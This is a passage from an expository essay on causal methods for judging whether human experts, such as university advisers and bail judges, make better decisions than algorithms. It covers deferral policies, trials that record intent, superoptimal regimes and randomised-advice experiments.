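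But universities employ advisers partly because a conversation can reveal something more important than anything in the files. Suppose advisers recommend disability services in one meeting in 1,000 overall, but in half of the meetings where a student mentions a disability. The factor is then about 1,000. An adviser who always acts on a particular fact violates the assumption for every Λ, as the adviser in the scholarship proof does. Choosing a small Λ also assumes that the adviser makes little use of private information, which is part of what the university wanted to find out.

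### Dividing cases between human and algorithm

Some recent methods use these ranges to decide which cases an algorithm should handle and which it should defer to a human. Gao and Yin (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, train two functions of the recorded features together: a router that sends each case to the human or the algorithm, and a policy that chooses the algorithm's action.

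To estimate how a policy would perform, the method weights each past decision by 1 divided by the probability of the action taken, so that unusual choices count for more. The true weight depends on private information. If the weight calculated from the features alone is W, the sensitivity model implies that the true weight is between 1 + (W − 1)/Λ and 1 + Λ(W − 1). For example, an action that the human takes half the time has W = 2, so with Λ = 4 its true weight is between 1.25 and 5. The method chooses the router and policy with the best result under the least favourable weights in this range.

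Gao and Yin illustrate this with cases that all have the same features. With their signs reversed so that higher scores are better, acting scores 2 when U = 1 and 0 when U = 0, while doing nothing scores 0 when U = 1 and 1 when U = 0. U is a fair coin, and the human acts with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. The human averages 1.2, while always acting would average 1. But the past cases in which the human acted averaged 1.6, so an algorithm that ignores private information would replace the human and do worse. With Λ = 4, the lowest average for always acting that fits the data is 1, so the robust method keeps the human.

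Keeping the human is right in this model, but the same records could come from a human who decides by coin toss whether to act, if the action scores 2 in 80 per cent of all cases. Always acting would then average 1.6, and keeping the human would lose 0.4 per case. The method keeps the human in both situations. This avoids replacing a human who might be better than the alternative, but it does not show that the human is better.

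Gao and Yin prove a similar guarantee. With high probability, the system's true loss relative to a baseline (either a fixed policy or the current human decisions) is no greater than the estimated worst case plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. So if the estimated worst case is an improvement and the sample is large enough, the system improves on the baseline. The proof assumes that Λ is large enough to cover the true weights, that outcomes are bounded, that every action has at least some minimum probability in every kind of case, and that the router and policy are limited in complexity.

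If the system must improve on the human, it can automate at Λ = 1.5 in the table, where always acting achieves at least 0.65, compared with the human's 0.64. At Λ = 2 the minimum is 0.58, so the system would defer to the human. With no limit on Λ it would always defer, unless human decisions carry a cost. If each one costs 0.1, as in some of Gao and Yin's simulations, the human's net result is 0.54, and the system would automate at Λ = 2.

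They also derive an ideal routing rule, which sends a case to the human when the human's expected result, after costs, is better than the policy's. When the policy is the best features-only rule and human decisions are free, the human gets every case where the human's advantage is positive. The derivation assumes that the true weights are known, but the records do not provide them.

Ghoummaid and Shalit start from ranges for the average outcome of each action. One simple policy acts if the whole range for the effect is above zero, does not act if it is all below zero, and defers to the human otherwise. For the table with Λ = 2, the range is −0.09 to 0.37, so this policy would defer. Their own method, CARED, also uses the outcomes of the human's decisions. It penalizes the algorithm's choice by the most that choice might lose compared with the other action. The penalty for deferring is low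 where the human's recorded outcome was good compared with the least that the other action would have achieved.

The paper proves that the choice with the lowest cost in a given case is at least as good as both the human's choice and the simple policy's, provided that the case's own two potential outcomes lie within the estimated ranges. This condition is much stricter than requiring the ranges to contain the averages. A student's term in the table is either good (1) or bad (0), and neither number lies between 0.58 and 0.79. For yes-or-no outcomes, the condition therefore fails whenever a range excludes both 0 and 1. The theorem also applies to one case at a time, including the human's recorded action and its outcome, whereas a deployed policy uses only the features.

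Ghoummaid and Shalit repeated one of Gao and Yin's simulations, in which the true Λ is about 12. CARED outperformed the human at every assumed value of Λ, but the earlier method did so only near the true value. Another experiment combined data on premature infants with simulated outcomes and an artificial expert who always chose correctly if the mother had worked during pregnancy, which was true in 59 per cent of cases. CARED performed best when it deferred about 60 per cent of cases. The system could learn where to defer because the expert's strength depended on a recorded feature. Both papers evaluate their methods with simulated or otherwise known outcomes, which real records of human decisions lack.

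Ghoummaid and Shalit also assume that people will decide deferred cases as they did before the system was introduced, though they acknowledge that deployment might change this. An adviser who receives only deferred cases might spend longer on each one, or might treat the deferral itself as a warning about the student.

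## Which further data or designs would answer the question

Each student's record lacks the outcome that would have followed the other action. A college can obtain such outcomes by assigning the action at random, and it learns most if the adviser first writes down what he or she would have done. The adviser meets the student, notes "timetable" or "no timetable", and only then opens an envelope containing the randomly assigned action. The note is the recorded intent, which statisticians also call the natural treatment value. It is the action the adviser would have taken if nobody had intervened.

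### Randomising the action after recording intent

The targeting, direct-effect and common-cause models produce the same records, but they predict different results for this trial. The table gives the share of good outcomes in each group:

| Adviser's intent | Assigned action | Targeting model | Direct-effect model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | Act | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Act | Don't act | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
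| Don't act | Act | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Don't act | Don't act | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

In the first and last rows, the lottery agrees with the adviser, so the college's records already contain these rates. The two middle rows are new. Subtracting gives the effect of acting in each group:

| | Targeting model | Direct-effect model | Common-cause model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the adviser would act | +0.28 | +0.16 | 0 |
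| Where the adviser would not | −0.08 | +0.16 | 0 |

The college can calculate the targeting gain from these effects. The gain is 0.09 in the targeting model and zero in the others. The trial also gives the average outcomes under always acting and never acting, so the college can compare the adviser with the best features-only rule.

In the targeting model, a trial with 1,000 students, 250 in each group, has a standard error of about 6 points for the difference between the two effects, so it would easily detect the difference of 36 points. Showing that the adviser does better than always acting is harder. The two policies differ only for students the adviser would leave alone, and it would take about 2,400 students to have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point harm that acting does to them.

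The trial relies on the assumptions that the assignment affects the student only through the action and that the adviser would otherwise have acted on the stated intent. The second assumption can fail because an adviser who knows that a lottery will decide has less reason to think hard. If the adviser in the targeting model wrote down a random answer in one case out of five, the measured gain would fall from 0.09 to 0.072, which understates the adviser's skill in ordinary work. The college can partly check for this by comparing the students whom the adviser intended to help and who got help with the helped students in the ordinary records. In this example, 69.6 per cent of the first group would have a good outcome, compared with 72 per cent of the second.

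### An ordinary trial combined with the records

Most trials don't record intent. When there are only two possible actions, the college can often work out the missing rates anyway. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, use the formula

E(Y(a) | A = 1 − a, x) = [E(Y(a) | x) − P(A = a | x) · E(Y | A = a, x)] / P(A = 1 − a | x).

The average outcome under "always act" is a weighted average over the students the adviser would help and those the adviser would not. An ordinary trial gives the overall average, and the records give the average for the students the adviser helps. Only the average for the other students is unknown, so we can solve for it.

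In the targeting model, an ordinary trial would have good outcomes for 60 per cent of students given help and 50 per cent of those not given it. In the records, 36 per cent of all students got help and did well, and 28 per cent got no help and did well. The missing rates are therefore (0.60 − 0.36)/0.5 = 0.48 for unhelped students if they had been helped, and (0.50 − 0.28)/0.5 = 0.44 for helped students if they had not been, as in the first table. The same calculation gives 0.72 and 0.56 in the direct-effect model, and 0.56 and 0.72 in the common-cause model.

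The formula requires both actions to occur at every value of X, and the trial and the records to describe the same population. Students who volunteer for a trial may differ from the rest. If the volunteers do 3 points better than other students under either action, the calculated effects in the targeting model become +0.22 and −0.02, each wrong by 6 points. The formula divides by the size of a group, which magnifies any error, most of all when the action is rare. If advisers act on 2 per cent of students, a one-point error in the trial's average outcome without the action becomes a 50-point error in the estimated effect on the students they help. Recording intent within the trial is therefore much better for a rare action.

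The formula also doesn't extend to three or more actions. The average outcome under "refer everyone to disability services" would then include students for whom the adviser would have chosen nearby classrooms and students for whom the adviser would have done nothing. The trial and the records give only a weighted average of the two groups' outcomes.

A trial with a third arm, in which the human decides as usual, avoids the problem of different populations. Stensrud and colleagues describe such a trial for intensive care, which randomly assigns each patient to admission, no admission or whatever the doctor prefers. Researchers have long run similar studies, called patient preference trials, in which patients in the third arm choose their own treatment. In the targeting model, the three arms would have 60, 50 and 64 per cent good outcomes. Researchers would also see from the third arm that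 the human acts half the time. A lottery that acted equally often would produce 55 per cent good outcomes, so the targeting gain is 0.64 minus 0.55, or 0.09. The same comparison works for any number of actions if each has its own arm.

An ordinary two-arm trial cannot answer the question by itself. In the targeting model, it would correctly identify "always act" as the best features-only rule, but a college that then imposed this rule on its advisers would lose 4 good outcomes in every 100. Stensrud and colleagues conclude that a clinician may be right to be sceptical of a rule learned from such a trial.

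### Using intent to choose the action

An organisation can also use recorded intent to make decisions. Stensrud and colleagues define a superoptimal regime, which takes into account both the features x and the action a′ that the human intends, and picks the action a with the highest value of

E(Y(a) | A = a′, X = x).

The rules that use both x and a′ include every features-only rule and the rule of always doing what the human intends. The best of them therefore does at least as well as both the best features-only rule and the human.

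With two possible actions, finding the superoptimal regime takes two comparisons at each value of X. The organisation should follow an intention to act if the human's average outcome is at least as good as the average from never acting. It should follow an intention not to act if the human's average is at least as good as the average from always acting. In the targeting model, the adviser's average of 0.64 is higher than the averages from these two fixed policies, 0.50 and 0.60, so the college should always follow the adviser. In the direct-effect model, always acting achieves 0.72, so the college should give the timetable to everybody.

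Sometimes the best policy is to do the opposite of what the human intends, because the human has useful private information but uses it badly. In the second split of 1,000 cases given earlier, the human acts mostly in cases where acting does harm. Acting lowers the share of good outcomes from 74.7 to 72 per cent among cases where the human would act, and raises it from 56 to 72 per cent among the others. Reversing every decision would produce good outcomes in 73.3 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent when following the human's decisions and 72 per cent when always acting.

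Stensrud and colleagues regard such a reversal as a reason to look for a systematic mistake. They give an example from the nineteenth century. In their account, hospitals sent women to elite teaching wards when doctors expected complications, and those women died more often of puerperal fever. The physician Ignaz Semmelweis found that doctors were coming to these wards from autopsies without washing their hands.

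Bareinboim and colleagues had used intent in a similar way in 2015 for bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards. They proposed that the agent should take into account the option it was about to choose, because whatever influenced that choice may also affect the reward. This can matter a lot, as in the earlier example with two coins, where the outcome is good when A matches U. Suppose a gambler senses U but always picks the opposite. In a trial, half the outcomes are good under either action, but the gambler always loses, and anyone who does the opposite of what the gambler intends always wins.

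A superoptimal regime still needs a human to meet each student and form an intention in the same way as before. Stensrud and colleagues warn that people may form intentions differently once they know that an algorithm uses their answers. An adviser who learns that the college reverses certain decisions may start making different ones, and the college would then be reversing good decisions. The researchers suggest asking people what they would have intended if they had not seen the study's results, though an adviser may find that hard to answer. Even if intentions don't change, a regime estimated from a small sample can do worse than the human.

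### Decisions made in sequence

*Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* proves that combining an ordinary trial with the records is no longer enough when decisions are repeated, as when an adviser sees the same student term after term. An initiation regime leaves decisions to the human up to some point and then switches to an algorithm. The switch can come at a different time for each person, and the algorithm can use the human's earlier choices.

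Suppose an adviser makes one decision in autumn and another in spring. To learn whether an algorithm should take over in spring, the college needs to know how students would do if the adviser chose in autumn and the algorithm chose in spring. The trial assigns both actions at random, and the adviser chooses both in the records, so neither source includes students for whom the adviser chose the autumn action and the spring action was assigned at random.

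A sequential-entry trial fills this gap. At each decision, some of the students not yet in the trial enter it by lottery, and researchers choose their actions at random from then on. The adviser continues to decide for the rest. With two decisions and no recorded features, this design needs seven arms instead of the four in an ordinary trial. Researchers have already run trials within cohorts, which have a related structure. In one, they followed 856 women aged 45 to 64 and then offered a treatment to a random selection of those with frequent or severe hot flashes.

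The best rule that uses the human's intent at every decision can do better than any initiation regime, but it requires people to keep stating their intentions after an algorithm has taken over. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* considers this difficult because people have little incentive to think about a choice they cannot enforce, and their answers may become unreliable after the algorithm repeatedly overrides them. An initiation regime needs no stated intentions after the switch. A 1998 trial of blood-thinning drugs used a similar approach for 79 per cent of patients in the computer's group, with doctors choosing the dose for the first three weeks, until the program had enough history for them to trust it.

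### The private information behind the intent

Recorded intent shows how well the human's choices match the benefits of acting, but it doesn't show what the human knew. The definition of an expertly targeted action depends on e(u) and τ(u), so it still requires U. Here is a model that gives the same trial results as the targeting model, in all four combinations of intent and assignment. U is 1 in half of all cases, and the human acts with probability 0.9 when U = 1 and 0.1 when U = 0. The probability of a good outcome is:

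| | With the action | Without the action |
|---|---|---|
| U = 1 | 0.75 | 0.425 |
| U = 0 | 0.45 | 0.575 |

In this model, 45 of every 50 actions are expertly targeted, compared with 40 in the targeting model. A trial that leaves out U cannot show which number is right.

If U has only two values, as Schechtman and colleagues assume, the trial can still show that some actions qualify. When the targeting gain at some x is positive, the human is more likely to act at the value of U for which acting helps more. If acting also helps on average where the human would act, it must help at that value of U, so all three conditions hold there.

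In practice, private information can take many values, and one intention can combine good and bad reasons. Suppose an adviser gives the timetable to some students because they have trouble walking and to an equal number because they dislike early classes. If it raises the first group's chance of a good term by 80 percentage points and lowers the second group's by 24, the average effect on the students who receive it is 28 points, as in the targeting model. A college that saw only this average might let the adviser continue as before, although the adviser would get better results by no longer acting on the second reason.

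The expert may not be the only one who could use the information behind the gain. As in the Georgia State study, it could come from grades recorded after enrolment, which are missing from X but easy for software to read.

### Randomising the algorithm's advice

Where the law requires a human to make the decision, researchers cannot assign the action at random, but they can randomise whether the human sees an algorithm's advice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment on first bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge at these hearings decides whether an arrested person can go free on a signature bond, which needs no deposit, or must deposit cash. Software called the Public Safety Assessment scores the person's risk of missing a court date, being arrested for a new crime and being arrested for a new violent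 crime. A fixed formula combines these scores with other information to recommend a signature bond or cash bail.

The interim data in their October 2024 preprint cover 1,891 first arrests. Ben-Michael and colleagues showed the recommendation to the judge in a random half of cases. The decisions were:

| Recommendation | Judge's decision | Without the advice | With the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
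| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Without seeing the recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in 30 per cent of cases. Seeing it reduced this to 24 per cent.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to somebody who then misses court or is arrested again, and imposing cash bail on somebody who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The second kind can't be observed, because nobody sees how a person given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because the cases were randomly assigned to two groups, the researchers can calculate the difference in mistakes between the groups.

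Suppose each group has 1,000 cases, and N people in each would behave well on a signature bond. Without the advice, the judge gives signature bonds to 600 people who behave well and 150 who don't. With the advice, the numbers are 596 and 144. The judge therefore imposes N − 600 unnecessary cash bails without the advice and N − 596 with it. We don't know N, but it cancels when we subtract, so the advice adds four unnecessary cash bails. It also removes six mistaken signature bonds, so it reduces mistakes by two per 1,000 cases.

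This reasoning assumes that the advice affects the arrested person's behaviour only through the judge's decision (an exclusion restriction). Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this fails if the judge tells people their scores and this changes their behaviour. They also assume that advice in one case doesn't influence decisions in others. This second assumption could fail if a judge learns from the scores which features matter and remembers them in cases without scores.

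The advice made no significant difference to the judge's rate of mistakes for any of the three outcomes. We can't infer from this whether the judge had useful private information, because the advice might not help a judge who knew more than the software or one who largely ignored it.

For the software alone, the data give only a range for the difference between its mistakes and the judge's. Outcomes are missing for people for whom the software recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail, which happened in 7.4 per cent of cases with the advice. Either the software or the judge was wrong in each of these cases, so the unknown outcomes can change the difference in mistakes by at most about 15 percentage points. The range was narrow enough to show that following the software in every case would have led to more unnecessary cash bails than the judge's own decisions and, for violent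 crime, more mistakes overall. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the language model Llama 3, given the same inputs, was also harsher than the judge.

However, a judge who does better than one algorithm may still do no better than the best features-only rule. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about criminal history plus age, and its recommendations were generally harsher than the judge's decisions. A judge with no private information could have beaten it just by being more lenient. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that whether the judge or the algorithm ranks higher depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. When the outcome is failure to appear in court, they can conclude that the judge does better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. The measure also ignores how people behave under cash bail, so it counts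 cash bail as correct for someone who would commit a new crime either way.

Advice can also change decisions without giving the decision-maker new information. The economist Albright studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. The results are consistent with judges worrying less about mistakes when they can point to a recommendation. If that is the reason, a change in decisions is weak evidence about what the judges knew.

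### Comparing people who receive similar cases

Courts often assign cases to judges by a rota or another method unrelated to the defendants. Because each judge then gets a similar mix of cases, differences in their results come from the judges. Angelova and colleagues used this to study how judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrode an algorithm. For each judge, they compared the misconduct rate among released defendants with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants. Holding the share fixed keeps a lenient judge from looking unskilled just for releasing more people.

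The algorithm would have released some defendants whom judges detained, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues estimate them by extrapolation. In an invented example, judges who release 70, 80 and 90 per cent of defendants below a certain risk score see misconduct rates of 12, 13 and 14 per cent. If the pattern continues, a judge who released all of these defendants would see a rate of 15 per cent, and so would an algorithm that did the same.

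They estimate that 10 per cent of judges outperform the algorithm when they override it, while nearly 70 per cent do no better than if they had overridden it at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent of the average rate. These figures depend heavily on the extrapolation. Simple bounds that allow any outcome for detained defendants put the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. Several other methods of extrapolation gave similar results, but none can show how defendants whom every judge detains would have behaved if released.

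A more familiar approach would use the judge as an instrument for release, which requires two further assumptions. One is monotonicity, which means that a judge who is more lenient overall would release everyone whom a stricter judge would release. This fails if, out of ten defendants, the stricter judge would release 1 to 6 and the more lenient judge would release 1 to 5 plus 7 and 8. Suppose only defendant 6 would commit a crime. The lenient judge then releases one more person, and there is one fewer crime. The usual calculation divides the change in crime by the change in releases, so it would imply that each additional release prevents a crime, when in fact the lenient judge is better at spotting defendant 6.

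Angelova and colleagues point out that monotonicity effectively requires all judges to be equally skilled at predicting misconduct, so assuming it rules out differences in skill from the start. Their method doesn't need this assumption, but it does need the extrapolation to be accurate and the judges to have the goal that the researchers attribute to them. By law, the judges in this city can consider only the risk of misconduct when deciding on release, but most advisers don't have a single goal like this.

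The exclusion restriction is that the choice of judge affects misconduct only through the decision to release. It can fail because judges also set conditions of release. Angelova and colleagues found that the more skilled judges were much more likely to require treatment for substance abuse or counselling. If these conditions prevent misconduct, some of the judges' apparent skill at prediction is skill at choosing conditions. A university would still want to credit an adviser for that skill, but it should not conclude that the adviser's forecasts are good.

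If instruments are valid and strong enough to identify the average outcome under each action, finding the superoptimal regime requires no further assumptions. Stensrud and colleagues show this by putting the estimated averages into the formula given earlier. But Georgia State would have struggled to use its advisers as instruments, because it had few of them and each affected students in many ways besides any one kind of advice.

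### Recording what the human knows

None of these designs identifies e(u) and τ(u), so a college that wants to check the definition directly has to record U. U would still be private in the relevant sense if the college kept it from the software. If the college in the targeting model recorded U for each student, it could calculate both quantities from its records and check all three conditions.

Recording U is enough only if U contains everything that affects both the action and the outcome. Otherwise, the same problem remains among students with the same recorded U. There must also be students with and without the action at each value of U, which won't happen if the adviser always makes the same choice for the same U. Recording U and assigning the action by lottery solves both problems, because researchers can then estimate τ(u) from the lottery and e(u) from the adviser's recorded intentions.

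Existing notes, like the advisers' comments at Georgia State, are a poor substitute because they don't show how often an adviser knew the same fact and did nothing. Having advisers answer a short list of questions after every meeting would show this, but it takes time and can change the decision. An adviser who has to answer "Does the student have trouble walking?" may ask about it for the first time. Students may also confide less if they know that the college will store what they say about their health or family.

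Rare traits also require very large samples. To estimate an action's effect to within 10 percentage points, a college needs about 400 students with the relevant trait, half of whom receive the action. If one student in 50 has the trait, the college must question about 20,000 students to find them. The questions will also leave out anything that nobody expected to matter.

Angelova and colleagues recorded some of the judges' private information less directly. The judges received reports with details the algorithm did not use, such as warnings from pretrial officers and a full description of the charges. The researchers also asked the judges to rank what they considered when setting monetary bail. Skilled judges gave much more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than less skilled judges, who gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The rankings suggest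 which information helps, but they don't show what a judge knew in a particular case or whether it changed the decision.

It would be easier to assume that experts choose well, as one model of the Utah judges does, but an analyst who does so cannot use the results to judge the experts. The results for bail judges also show that the assumption can be badly wrong for most people in a profession. Skill varies, and Angelova and colleagues cite Currie and MacLeod (2020), among others, as showing that strict guidelines can do harm when skill varies. A university would miss such differences if it assumed that its advisers were equally competent or bound them all to the same rule.

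### Where a lottery would be wrong

The trial that answers most of the question requires advisers to withhold help from students they believe need it. Withholding help is easiest to defend when nobody has good evidence about whether the help works, and hardest to defend for a student who cannot walk between classrooms. Much of the adviser's value may come from cases like that student's.

A college could let advisers exempt students from the lottery. Suppose they exempt ten of every 50 students they intend to help. The college then sees how these ten do with help but not how they would have done without it, so it knows the average effect on the 50 only to within 20 percentage points. If it leaves the ten out of the analysis, its estimate applies only to the students the advisers were least sure about.

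The college could also randomise only among students whom the adviser would not help, and offer the timetable to half of them. Nobody would lose help that an adviser wanted to give. In the targeting model, however, 48 per cent of these students would do well with the timetable and 56 per cent without it, so the timetable would make them worse off on average. Together with the records, this result would show that giving the timetable to everyone produces 60 per cent good outcomes, fewer than the adviser's 64, and that the college should not replace its advisers with that rule. The college still wouldn't know how the other students would do without help, so the targeting gain could be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.20.

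When a service has too few places, a lottery is sometimes a fair way to allocate them. If advisers name 60 students for 40 places, drawing lots among the 60 shows how much the service helps students whom advisers would choose. Courts have fewer such opportunities, because they cannot jail people by lottery, and releasing someone whom a judge considers dangerous puts others at risk. Randomising the advice, as in Dane County, leaves every decision to the judge but answers the question less completely.
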